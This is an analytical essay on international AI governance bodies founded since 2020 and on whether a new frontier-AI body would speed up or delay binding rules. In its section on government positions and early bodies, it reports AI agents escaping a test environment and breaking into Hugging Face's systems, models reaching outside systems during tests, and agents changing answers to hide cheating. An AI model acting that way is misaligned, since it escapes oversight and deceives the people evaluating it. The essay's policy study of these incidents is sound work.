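Her 70 organisations include many that are little known outside their regions. The twelve in the first table are nearly all famous, which can distort the apparent odds of success. Suppose governments create 100 weak bodies and 20 of them later gain enforcement powers. Scholars write about 15 of those 20, because there was a change to describe, but about only ten of the 80 that stayed weak. A reader of the case studies would find that 15 of 25 bodies, or 60 percent, gained powers, when the true figure is 20 percent. Adding well-known failures such as the Biological Weapons Convention reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because scholars write only about the failures that interest them.

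Large samples reduce this problem but force researchers to turn complicated histories into scores. Hooghe and colleagues found a coding error in the second version of their data that had changed some organisations' delegation scores, and they now ask users to work with the fourth version. The enforcement scale is also flawed because it puts FATF and CITES at the same level, although a FATF listing can disturb a whole banking system and a CITES suspension stops a trade in animals and plants.

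The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without the body. Downs's ideal test of enforcement would compare deep agreements that differ only in whether they have penalties. He doubts that enough such pairs exist, because states usually add penalties to deep agreements. A test of early founding would need similar problems, some with a weak body from the start and some without one, but governments don't assign bodies to problems at random.

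Air pollution in Europe offers a rare partial substitute. The Sofia Protocol of 1988, a UN agreement on nitrogen oxides, grew out of the loose 1979 convention on cross-border pollution. Many of its members also had to obey a European Union directive with much stronger enforcement. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* uses a difference-in-differences comparison to separate the two, and attributes the protocol's apparent effect on emissions to the directive. If that is right, the fall in emissions is not evidence that starting with research and meetings works. Researchers could make the comparison because some countries were under one set of rules and not the other. The IAEA and WHO cover almost every country, so there are too few non-members for a similar comparison.

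## International AI bodies founded since 2020

Since 2020, governments have founded five international bodies that deal only with AI and have opened one binding AI treaty for signature. None of the bodies can inspect or penalise a government, and the treaty has not yet taken effect.

| Body or treaty | Founding document | Members | Enforcement level in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI (2020) | Joint statement | 15 countries at first, 44 after a merger | 0 |
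| Network of national AI safety institutes (2024) | Mission statement | Ten founding members | 0 |
| UN scientific panel on AI (2025) | General Assembly resolution | 40 experts | 0 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (2025) | The same resolution | Open to all UN members | 0 |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (2026) | Treaty, probably not yet in force | 38 signatories | 0 |
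| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Treaty, not yet in force | 21 signatories, one ratification | 1, once in force |

### The Global Partnership on AI

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), every G7 country except the United States supported the idea. The Americans joined in 2020, partly to influence the new body and partly to build a coalition to isolate China. They disliked the resemblance to the climate panel, so the proposed panel became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). They also wanted it housed at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies that had adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019.

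GPAI began with 15 members and had 29 four years later, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. By then, other members felt that Canada and France controlled the work, because the two founders had set up centres in Montreal and Paris to run the expert groups. Money and staff turnover were also problems. To attract members, the founders had said that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, but foreign governments found it almost impossible to pay a centre that belonged to another government. Brookings recommends that any new body have at least 5 to 7 million dollars a year guaranteed for five years.

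The members also disagreed about what GPAI was for. Its experts expected to recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that only official bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission could do that, and wanted GPAI to produce practical tools. Meanwhile, the OECD's own experts wrote a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems, and began tracking AI incidents.

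In July 2024 the OECD announced that GPAI would merge with its AI work. The combined group had 44 countries, kept the GPAI name and could draw on the OECD's regular dues. Brookings expected this to solve all three problems and to give GPAI's experts a direct way to shape OECD recommendations. Those recommendations are soft law, so the merger gave GPAI a better chance of influencing standards but no power to check whether anyone follows them. In February 2025 the OECD began collecting reports from AI companies on how they apply a voluntary G7 code of conduct. This resembles level 1, except that companies rather than states write the reports, and any company can decline.

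The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) also began as a small G7 project without a treaty, but its founders asked it to write standards from the start. The founders of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) never agreed that it should write standards, which explains its lack of authority better than its recent founding does.

### The network of safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government offices that test advanced models, in November 2023. A year later, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Mission Statement* describes what the ten members "intend" to do together on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at different stages of development, but it creates no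 legal duties. The institutes do the work with their own staff and money.

For the first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta language model that anyone could download, so they did not need special access. They found that small differences in method could change the results. A larger group then tested two models in ten languages. A third exercise, in 2025, examined leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity in AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

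An inspectorate would need this kind of work. ICAO's auditors could not compare countries until they had a common list of questions. Similarly, if two laboratories got different results from the same model, those results could not support a finding against its developer. But no government has agreed to accept the network's results as a judgement on itself or its companies, so the network remains at level 0.

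Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported, and it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and names Britain as coordinator. The two leading institutes had already changed their names that year. The British one replaced "safety" with "security", and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

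The new name may mean that members care less about preventing harm, or only that measurement was the part of the work they could all still support. They have since produced a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests, announced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes further work on best practice at a meeting in Seoul.

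One member of the network, the European Commission, has much stronger powers at home. Under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, it can evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers. This authority comes from EU law, so the Commission would keep it if the network closed. The American aviation regulator was in a similar position in the early 1990s, when it judged foreign governments by ICAO's standards before ICAO did.

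### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution creating a scientific panel on AI and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in a yearly report, which should inform policy without prescribing it. Governments and others can discuss the panel's findings at the forum. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI.

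*UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the 40 experts in February 2026, and that their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The second is due in New York in May 2027.

The panel published a preliminary report in Geneva. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. At the meeting, Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a network for training and cooperation, a global fund for AI and a project on environmental transparency. Hickok and colleagues, whose organisation had proposed an international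 panel, see governments converging on rules based on human rights. The announcements are weak evidence of that, because a pledge is soft law at most and Mills doubts that the fund will receive any money.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes too far in arguing that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation. Scientific assessments helped governments agree on the ozone treaties, and the climate panel published its first report two years before the 1992 climate convention. He is right that the UN has given neither AI body the task of drafting a treaty. If a treaty does come, the climate panel's history suggests that the power to enforce it would go to other bodies. Governments gave the power to review and penalise to the climate treaty's own committees, and the panel went on writing reports.

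### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) counts 29 signatories, including Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

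SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37 countries by region: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, cites a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half of the world's land and population, and notes that most have limited AI technology of their own. The list does not include the United States, Japan, India, Britain or any member of the European Union.

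Signing the agreement does not by itself make a state a member, although SESEC calls the 37 states members. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it in November 2026, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said there were 38 founding members and described China as taking the lead in ratifying, so the agreement probably still had fewer than three ratifications.

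The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. Its functions are to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, train people, coordinate national strategies and technical standards, encourage open-source development, promote global governance alongside the UN, and cooperate with other organisations. Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article, and none of these functions includes the power to inspect, rule on a breach or impose a penalty. WAICO would therefore start at level 0.

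Its voting rules are stronger than its functions. A Council of all members makes decisions and must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, as long as two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough with 29 members, and one vote with three members. Fractions have to be rounded up, so the correct numbers are 14 and two, unless some of those present abstain.

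The Council decides by majority vote, and no member has a veto, not even China. Hooghe and Marks would call this pooling. FATF's members pool less authority, since FATF decides by consensus. Governments may have found majority voting easy to accept because the Council has so little authority over them.

Members will fund WAICO through yearly contributions, on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's. WAICO can also earn revenue from projects and accept contributions from other governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these, and they must not distort the organisation's aims. Company money would still be awkward if members ever wanted WAICO to check what companies do. SESEC reported in August that WAICO was still settling its leadership.

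Some Chinese scholars want a stronger WAICO. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang proposes that it set binding safety standards, monitor compliance and settle disputes. Members would begin with a framework convention and add duties through protocols. Huang cites ICAO as proof that having states disclose where their rules differ from shared standards can create a habit of compliance without sanctions. But the threat of losing air routes also pressed governments to comply with ICAO's standards.

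WAICO could still gain enforcement authority, because its Council can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. Trade suspensions under CITES began with a committee that the treaty's members had created themselves. For now, though, WAICO's signatories have other priorities. Countries that join for training and cheap technology have little reason to ask for inspectors, nor does China have much reason to invite them into its own companies.

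### A binding treaty that binds nobody yet

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, instead negotiated a treaty, starting talks in spring 2022. GPPi, a research institute in Berlin, points out that countries outside Europe can join the organisation's conventions, which gave a regional body a way to set global rules. The convention is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy. Ministers adopted it in May 2024, and it opened for signature that September.

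After two years, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence had 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, and this was still the only ratification in mid-October, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Magliveras, writing in August, missed the EU's ratification and counted none.

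Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU has ratified it but is not a Council member, so the treaty needs at least four more ratifications, including at least three from Council members. It then takes effect after at least three months. Until then it does not bind even the EU, although the Council of Europe already calls the EU its first party.

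The text (Council of Europe (2024)) has large exemptions:

- National defence is outside its scope.
- States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law.
- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

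The research exemption matters most for frontier AI, because a company may train a model and use it internally for months before any release.

Governments must apply the convention's principles to their own authorities, but for private companies they may either apply the principles or take "other appropriate measures". According to the declarations on Overheid.nl, the EU and Norway will apply the principles to companies, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. Since the EU's companies already have to obey the AI Act, ratifying added little to their obligations. Downs would call the treaty shallow for the EU and would not be surprised that it ratified first.

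Each party to the convention must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and regularly after that. It must also have a domestic authority that oversees compliance. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose. The convention provides for no international inspections or penalties, so it will start at level 1. The conference can consider additions to the text, so stricter duties could be added later.

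A person whose rights an AI system has violated may get more help from an older treaty. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated a protester's rights, partly by using facial recognition to find and arrest him in the Moscow metro. The court relied on the 1950 human rights convention, which does not mention AI. It could make a level 3 finding about an AI system because governments had accepted its authority decades earlier for other reasons. This supports Koremenos's observation that states usually give enforcement to an existing institution, which need not have been founded to deal with the subject.

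### What a few years can show

None of these bodies has moved up the scale. GPAI gained a more stable institutional base and the network agreed on some test methods, but neither gained authority over a government.

That is weak evidence about their future. Of the twelve older bodies, only GATT had authorised a penalty by the time it was as old as GPAI is now. Penalties under the ozone treaties and FATF came later.

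A rough calculation shows how weak the evidence is. The five bodies and the convention have existed for about 12 years in total. If each had the same chance r of gaining an enforcement power in any year, then

chance of no change in 12 years = (1 − r)¹²

The result is 54 percent if r is 5 percent and 89 percent if r is 1 percent. A person who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now put about 62 percent on the lower one, so the 12 years are only weak evidence for it. They are even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because the older bodies tended to gain their powers late.

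The AI bodies' founding documents are better evidence of whether they will gain enforcement powers than their short record since. ICAO and the IAEA took decades to use some of their powers, but those powers were already in their charters. The governments that drafted the AI documents could have copied the inspection and penalty clauses from those charters, but left them out. Members of the AI bodies would therefore have to agree on new powers, as FATF's members did, or obtain them from another institution. The 21 governments that called for a new supervisory body in September 2026 were asking for powers that no existing AI body has.

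## Would a frontier AI body founded now speed up binding rules or delay them?

The September call asks for less than many summaries suggest. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the 21 September text, signed by 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc counted 21 countries when the Dutch government published it a day later. The call asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Enabling verification might mean sending inspectors, or only helping governments check one another. The call tells companies to include mandatory testing in their safety protocols but doesn't ask governments to require it by law, and it doesn't mention penalties. A body along these lines would start at level 2 at most.

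The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Kenya, but not the United States or China, whose companies build most of the strongest models.

### Where the main governments stand

On 23 September, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the incidents that led up to the meeting. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems during tests.

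The Council heard from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. All four wanted better reporting of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic also proposed a system for states to verify one another's commitments.

The American government has opposed international control all year. In February, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI (Daily Tribune, *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). At the Council meeting, Kratsios warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed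 to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The White House and leading AI companies published their own alternative in October, a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary step towards self-regulation.

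China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). That falls well short of accepting inspectors, and the AI organisation China had just founded had none. Russia told the UN Security Council that each state should decide its own controls and that international talks must proceed by consensus (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026).

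Washington and Beijing have begun to deal with each other directly on AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Trump said he and President Xi agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), notes that he gave no details.

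Britain hopes to broker a wider agreement when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented the country as an impartial mediator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027* (2026). Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), drawing on a Politico story, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable.

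On 9 November Britain, France and Japan, which had stayed out of the September call, signed a declaration in Paris with six other countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026)). The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, and developers commit to mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use, but the declaration creates no body to check whether they do. On 24 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further, asking the Security Council for a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

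### What an early body could contribute

A standing body gives governments a forum in which to act after a disaster. The IAEA had guidelines, staff and a conference ready in 1986, and governments adopted two treaties within five months of Chernobyl. About five months after the Hugging Face break-in, governments had produced appeals, a declaration and a bilateral channel, but no treaty. The break-in did far less damage than Chernobyl, so the lack of a forum explains only part of the difference.

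If governments do agree on a treaty quickly, its most likely subject is incident reporting. The speakers at the Council, the Paris signatories and Britain all want it, and even the United States has accepted a channel with China. Such a treaty would require little of governments, so Downs would expect them to agree to it without penalties. WHO's record suggests that companies might hide incidents, because a company that reports an escaped agent may lose customers or face lawsuits, while a competitor that hides an escape loses nothing unless somebody finds out. A reporting body would need its own sources of information, as WHO has had since 2005, and a way to protect companies that come forward.

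The need to develop inspection methods is a better reason to start early. The designers of the chemical weapons inspectorate could borrow from the IAEA, but AI inspectors would have fewer tested methods to copy. They could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use much as nuclear inspectors count fuel rods. But developers can copy a finished model, unlike plutonium, and the first joint tests by national AI institutes showed that small differences in method change the results. Bengio told the Council that AI agents had changed their answers to hide cheating. Inspectors need to learn how to test a system that may behave differently during the test, and they could start before any state is required to admit them.

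This may not require a new organisation. The network of national institutes is already comparing methods, using staff paid by their home governments. An international body would have to compete for the same small group of experts with companies that pay far more. A few good staff can greatly change an institution, as GATT's lawyers did, but the Global Partnership on AI struggled even to collect its members' contributions.

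Opt-out rule-making, in which a new rule binds every member that doesn't reject it, has given WHO new binding text quickly and could help AI rules keep up with the technology. However, a body needs a treaty before it can make rules this way, so governments would first have to agree on a binding charter. The United States could also reject each new rule, as it rejected the WHO amendments whose drafting it had started.

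Koremenos found that states usually give the power to punish to an existing organisation, which is another reason to found an AI body early. But states may pass over the organisation that specialises in the subject, as happened with WIPO. Governments that want to punish an AI developer in 2032 might prefer the European Commission or American export officials to a UN body that has spent five years publishing reports.

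### How an early body could cause delay

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compare a single AI organisation with several smaller ones. A central body would have more political influence, spare poor countries the cost of attending many forums, and make it harder for governments to choose the forum with the weakest rules. It would also be slow to adapt, and would often have to choose between a wide membership and demanding rules. They conclude that a well-designed central body could help, but that locking in an inadequate one could be worse than keeping governance split among several bodies.

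The tradeoff between broad membership and demanding rules is serious in AI because leaving out the United States or China would exclude most of the developers that matter, while including both would probably mean rules that both already follow. Downs found that nearly a third of broad, weak environmental agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The ozone treaties are the main counterexample, but their members had substitutes for the gases, and nobody has a substitute for a frontier model that is as useful and clearly safer.

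An early body could also give governments an excuse to wait. Britain is already putting an international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Shaffer and Pollack's warning that soft law can undermine binding rules applies better to the American Joint Commitment, which lets the White House reply that it is already managing frontier AI.

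Some voluntary arrangements have become binding. ICAO's voluntary assessments became compulsory audits after about three years, and the IMO's became compulsory after about ten. Voluntary climate targets have shown no sign of becoming binding since 2015. Volunteers in aviation and shipping admitted inspectors, so governments could see how an inspection worked before they had to accept one, whereas climate pledges gave them no such experience. An AI body that starts with voluntary inspections therefore seems less likely to delay binding rules than one that starts with voluntary promises, although the governments that resist inspection most will be the last to volunteer.

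The twelve older cases provide little evidence on capture by companies, because most of those bodies supervised governments. An AI body may be more exposed to capture, because developers have the models, the computing power and many of the experts, and in Paris as many companies signed as governments. An international body could reduce this risk by auditing national regulators, as ICAO does, and leaving them to regulate the companies. That works only if the national regulators are also independent of the companies.

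Rival bodies already exist. China has its new organisation, the UN has a panel and a Global Dialogue, and the G7 has its code of conduct. Kazakhstan signed both the founding agreement of China's organisation and the September call. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the United States sent only a working-level delegation to the UN's Geneva meeting. Another body would reduce this fragmentation only if it absorbed some of the others, as the OECD did with the Global Partnership.

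Finally, a charter may age badly, as the list of diseases in the health regulations and the 1972 limits on nuclear inspectors did. A rule based on computing power would age faster. If developers become a times more efficient each year, then after t years

computing power needed = computing power needed today ÷ aᵗ

Suppose a rule covers every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and training becomes three times as efficient each year. After three years, a developer could match a model that is now at the threshold with about 4 percent of the computing power, and so escape the rule. The parties to the Montreal Protocol solved a similar problem by allowing existing limits to be tightened by vote. For an AI threshold to keep up, such votes would have to pass more than once a year, over the opposition of governments that want to slow them down.

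### Who would apply the penalty

Scholars have proposed several ways to give an AI agreement more force. Belfield wants an inspection agency modelled on the IAEA, backed by an agreement not to sell advanced chips to countries without certified regulation. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that certifies countries instead of companies. Its members would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop selling chips to those countries. A treaty could also set duties that begin only when AI reaches a defined capability, building on the September call's thresholds. Or governments could start with their own laws and coordinate them later.

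| Route | Task of the international body | Who would apply the penalty | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency (Belfield) | Monitor national regulation and large computing centres | Countries that export chips | IAEA and the NPT's rule on supply |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Audit and certify countries | Countries that control markets and chips | ICAO audits and FATF lists |
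| Treaty with thresholds | Decide when AI has crossed a threshold | Nobody, unless the treaty names someone | WHO emergency declarations |
| Domestic law first | None at first; later, common standards | National regulators, against companies | American aviation checks and port inspections |

The first two routes depend on chips. A few places, including the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, control most of the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. A country that wants to train large models needs these chips as badly as Belgium once needed American reactor fuel. But no other exporter is likely to cut off the United States. The United States also began restricting chip sales to China in 2022 for its own strategic reasons, which gave China a strong incentive to make chips itself. If China could do so, suppliers would lose influence over it, as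 they did over Iran once it could enrich uranium.

Access to models may become a second source of influence. In June 2026 G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Such a scheme could easily make access conditional on following safety rules, but the American government, which currently wants no international rules, would again control the penalty.

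Trager and colleagues' ban on imports has the same difficulty that the ozone negotiators met in 1993. Customs officers can't tell whether a company used an uncertified model, for example to design a shoe or answer customers' questions. The ban on chip exports is easier to enforce because chips are physical and expensive, although smugglers can hide them.

A treaty whose duties apply only once a model crosses a threshold would be easier to sign, since governments accept distant duties more readily than immediate ones. But someone would have to announce that a model had crossed the threshold, and the government whose company built it would have the most reason to dispute the test. WHO's Director-General can declare an emergency over a government's objection, and an AI treaty could copy that power. However, WHO members ignored much of the advice that followed such declarations. According to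 Brookings, the UN's scientific panel on AI points to another difficulty, which is that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

Starting with domestic law has the most historical support. The United States was restricting foreign airlines, and European ports were detaining ships, before ICAO or the IMO sent inspectors to governments. The European Union can already fine developers of general-purpose models, and few large developers want to lose its market. Its law has less effect on a company that keeps its strongest model for internal use outside the EU. Other governments might also retaliate, as the United States threatened to do over the shipping fee. Still, domestic law carries a penalty from the first day, and an international body could work on common tests in the meantime. Britain's plan to seek agreement abroad before legislating at home reverses the order that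 worked in aviation and shipping.

### Historical delays beside AI forecasts

If governments founded a frontier AI body in 2027, it would authorise its first penalty in 2031 at GATT's pace, in 2039 at FATF's pace, and in 2072 or later at the median pace of the twelve older cases.

Several forecasters expect AI to change far sooner. The AI Futures Project thinks AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development a great deal (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, November 2026). Others expect a longer wait. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published the same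 month.

These dates refer to different milestones, and none is a forecast of when a disaster would occur or when governments would most need rules. But if the AI Futures Project is right, a new international body would come too late to help, and only existing tools, such as domestic law and direct talks between Washington and Beijing, could affect what happens in 2027. If Erdil's median is right, a body that developed as fast as FATF would be ready a year before the date he forecasts.

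The date also affects how much entrenchment matters. Suppose that governments have the same chance p of agreeing on binding rules each year, and that they then need s years to set up inspections. With n years left, the chance of having working rules in time is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ

An early body shortens s because it already has staff and methods, but it lowers p if it also gives governments an excuse to wait. The figures below are invented to compare the two effects and are measured from the end of 2026.

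| | Yearly chance of agreement | Set-up time | Working rules by end of 2030 | Working rules by end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early body | 10% | 4 years | 0% | 65% |
| Early body, mild entrenchment | 8% | 1 year | 22% | 66% |
| Early body, strong entrenchment | 5% | 1 year | 14% | 49% |

With four years left, the early body is worth having even if it halves the chance of agreement each year, because without it there is no time to set up inspections. With 14 years left, mild entrenchment roughly cancels out the time saved, and strong entrenchment makes the body harmful. People who expect rapid progress therefore have more reason than those who agree with Erdil to accept an imperfect body now rather than hold out for a good charter.

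The result depends on the body saving three years. If it saved only one, mild entrenchment would reduce the chance of binding rules by 2040 to 60 percent, which is worse than having no body. A forum that only holds meetings would probably save very little time. The calculation also assumes that governments could found the body immediately, but China's organisation took a year to go from proposal to signature and was still waiting for ratifications four months later.

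### Clauses that could limit entrenchment

Founders could write a power to inspect into the charter and let each state decide when to accept it. The IAEA's Statute did this, and the European human rights convention did something similar with its court. The body could then practise inspections in willing countries without a new treaty for each step. But the United States and China might never accept, and inspectors would learn little about frontier models in countries without frontier developers.

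They could also let a majority tighten rules for everyone, as the ozone treaties do. This would stop a single government from vetoing changes and help thresholds keep up with the technology. But a government that fears losing a vote can leave or refuse to join. The United States needed to give only a year's notice to withdraw from the climate convention.

An AI body's charter could also make a response automatic unless members vote to stop it, as the WTO did for rulings and the 2015 Iran deal did for sanctions. For example, it could require an inspection after every serious incident unless two-thirds of members objected. Opponents of such a rule tend to look for another way to block it. The United States blocked the appointment of WTO judges, and Russia and China vetoed the panel that would have monitored the restored sanctions on Iran.

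A clause could state that joining the body doesn't satisfy any duty under national law and that members may adopt stricter rules. CITES trade suspensions rely on a similar right of each member to go further than the treaty. The clause would protect the European Union's law from the argument that an international standard has replaced it, but it couldn't stop a minister from telling parliament that a national law should wait for the next summit.

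The most direct protection would be an expiry date. The charter could close the body after five years unless members had adopted binding rules and independent inspections. Members could extend the deadline, as governments have done with the annex to the Pandemic Agreement. If they didn't extend it, the inspectors would take other jobs, perhaps shortly before a disaster made governments want them. A government that opposes binding rules could also get rid of the body by blocking them until the date passed.
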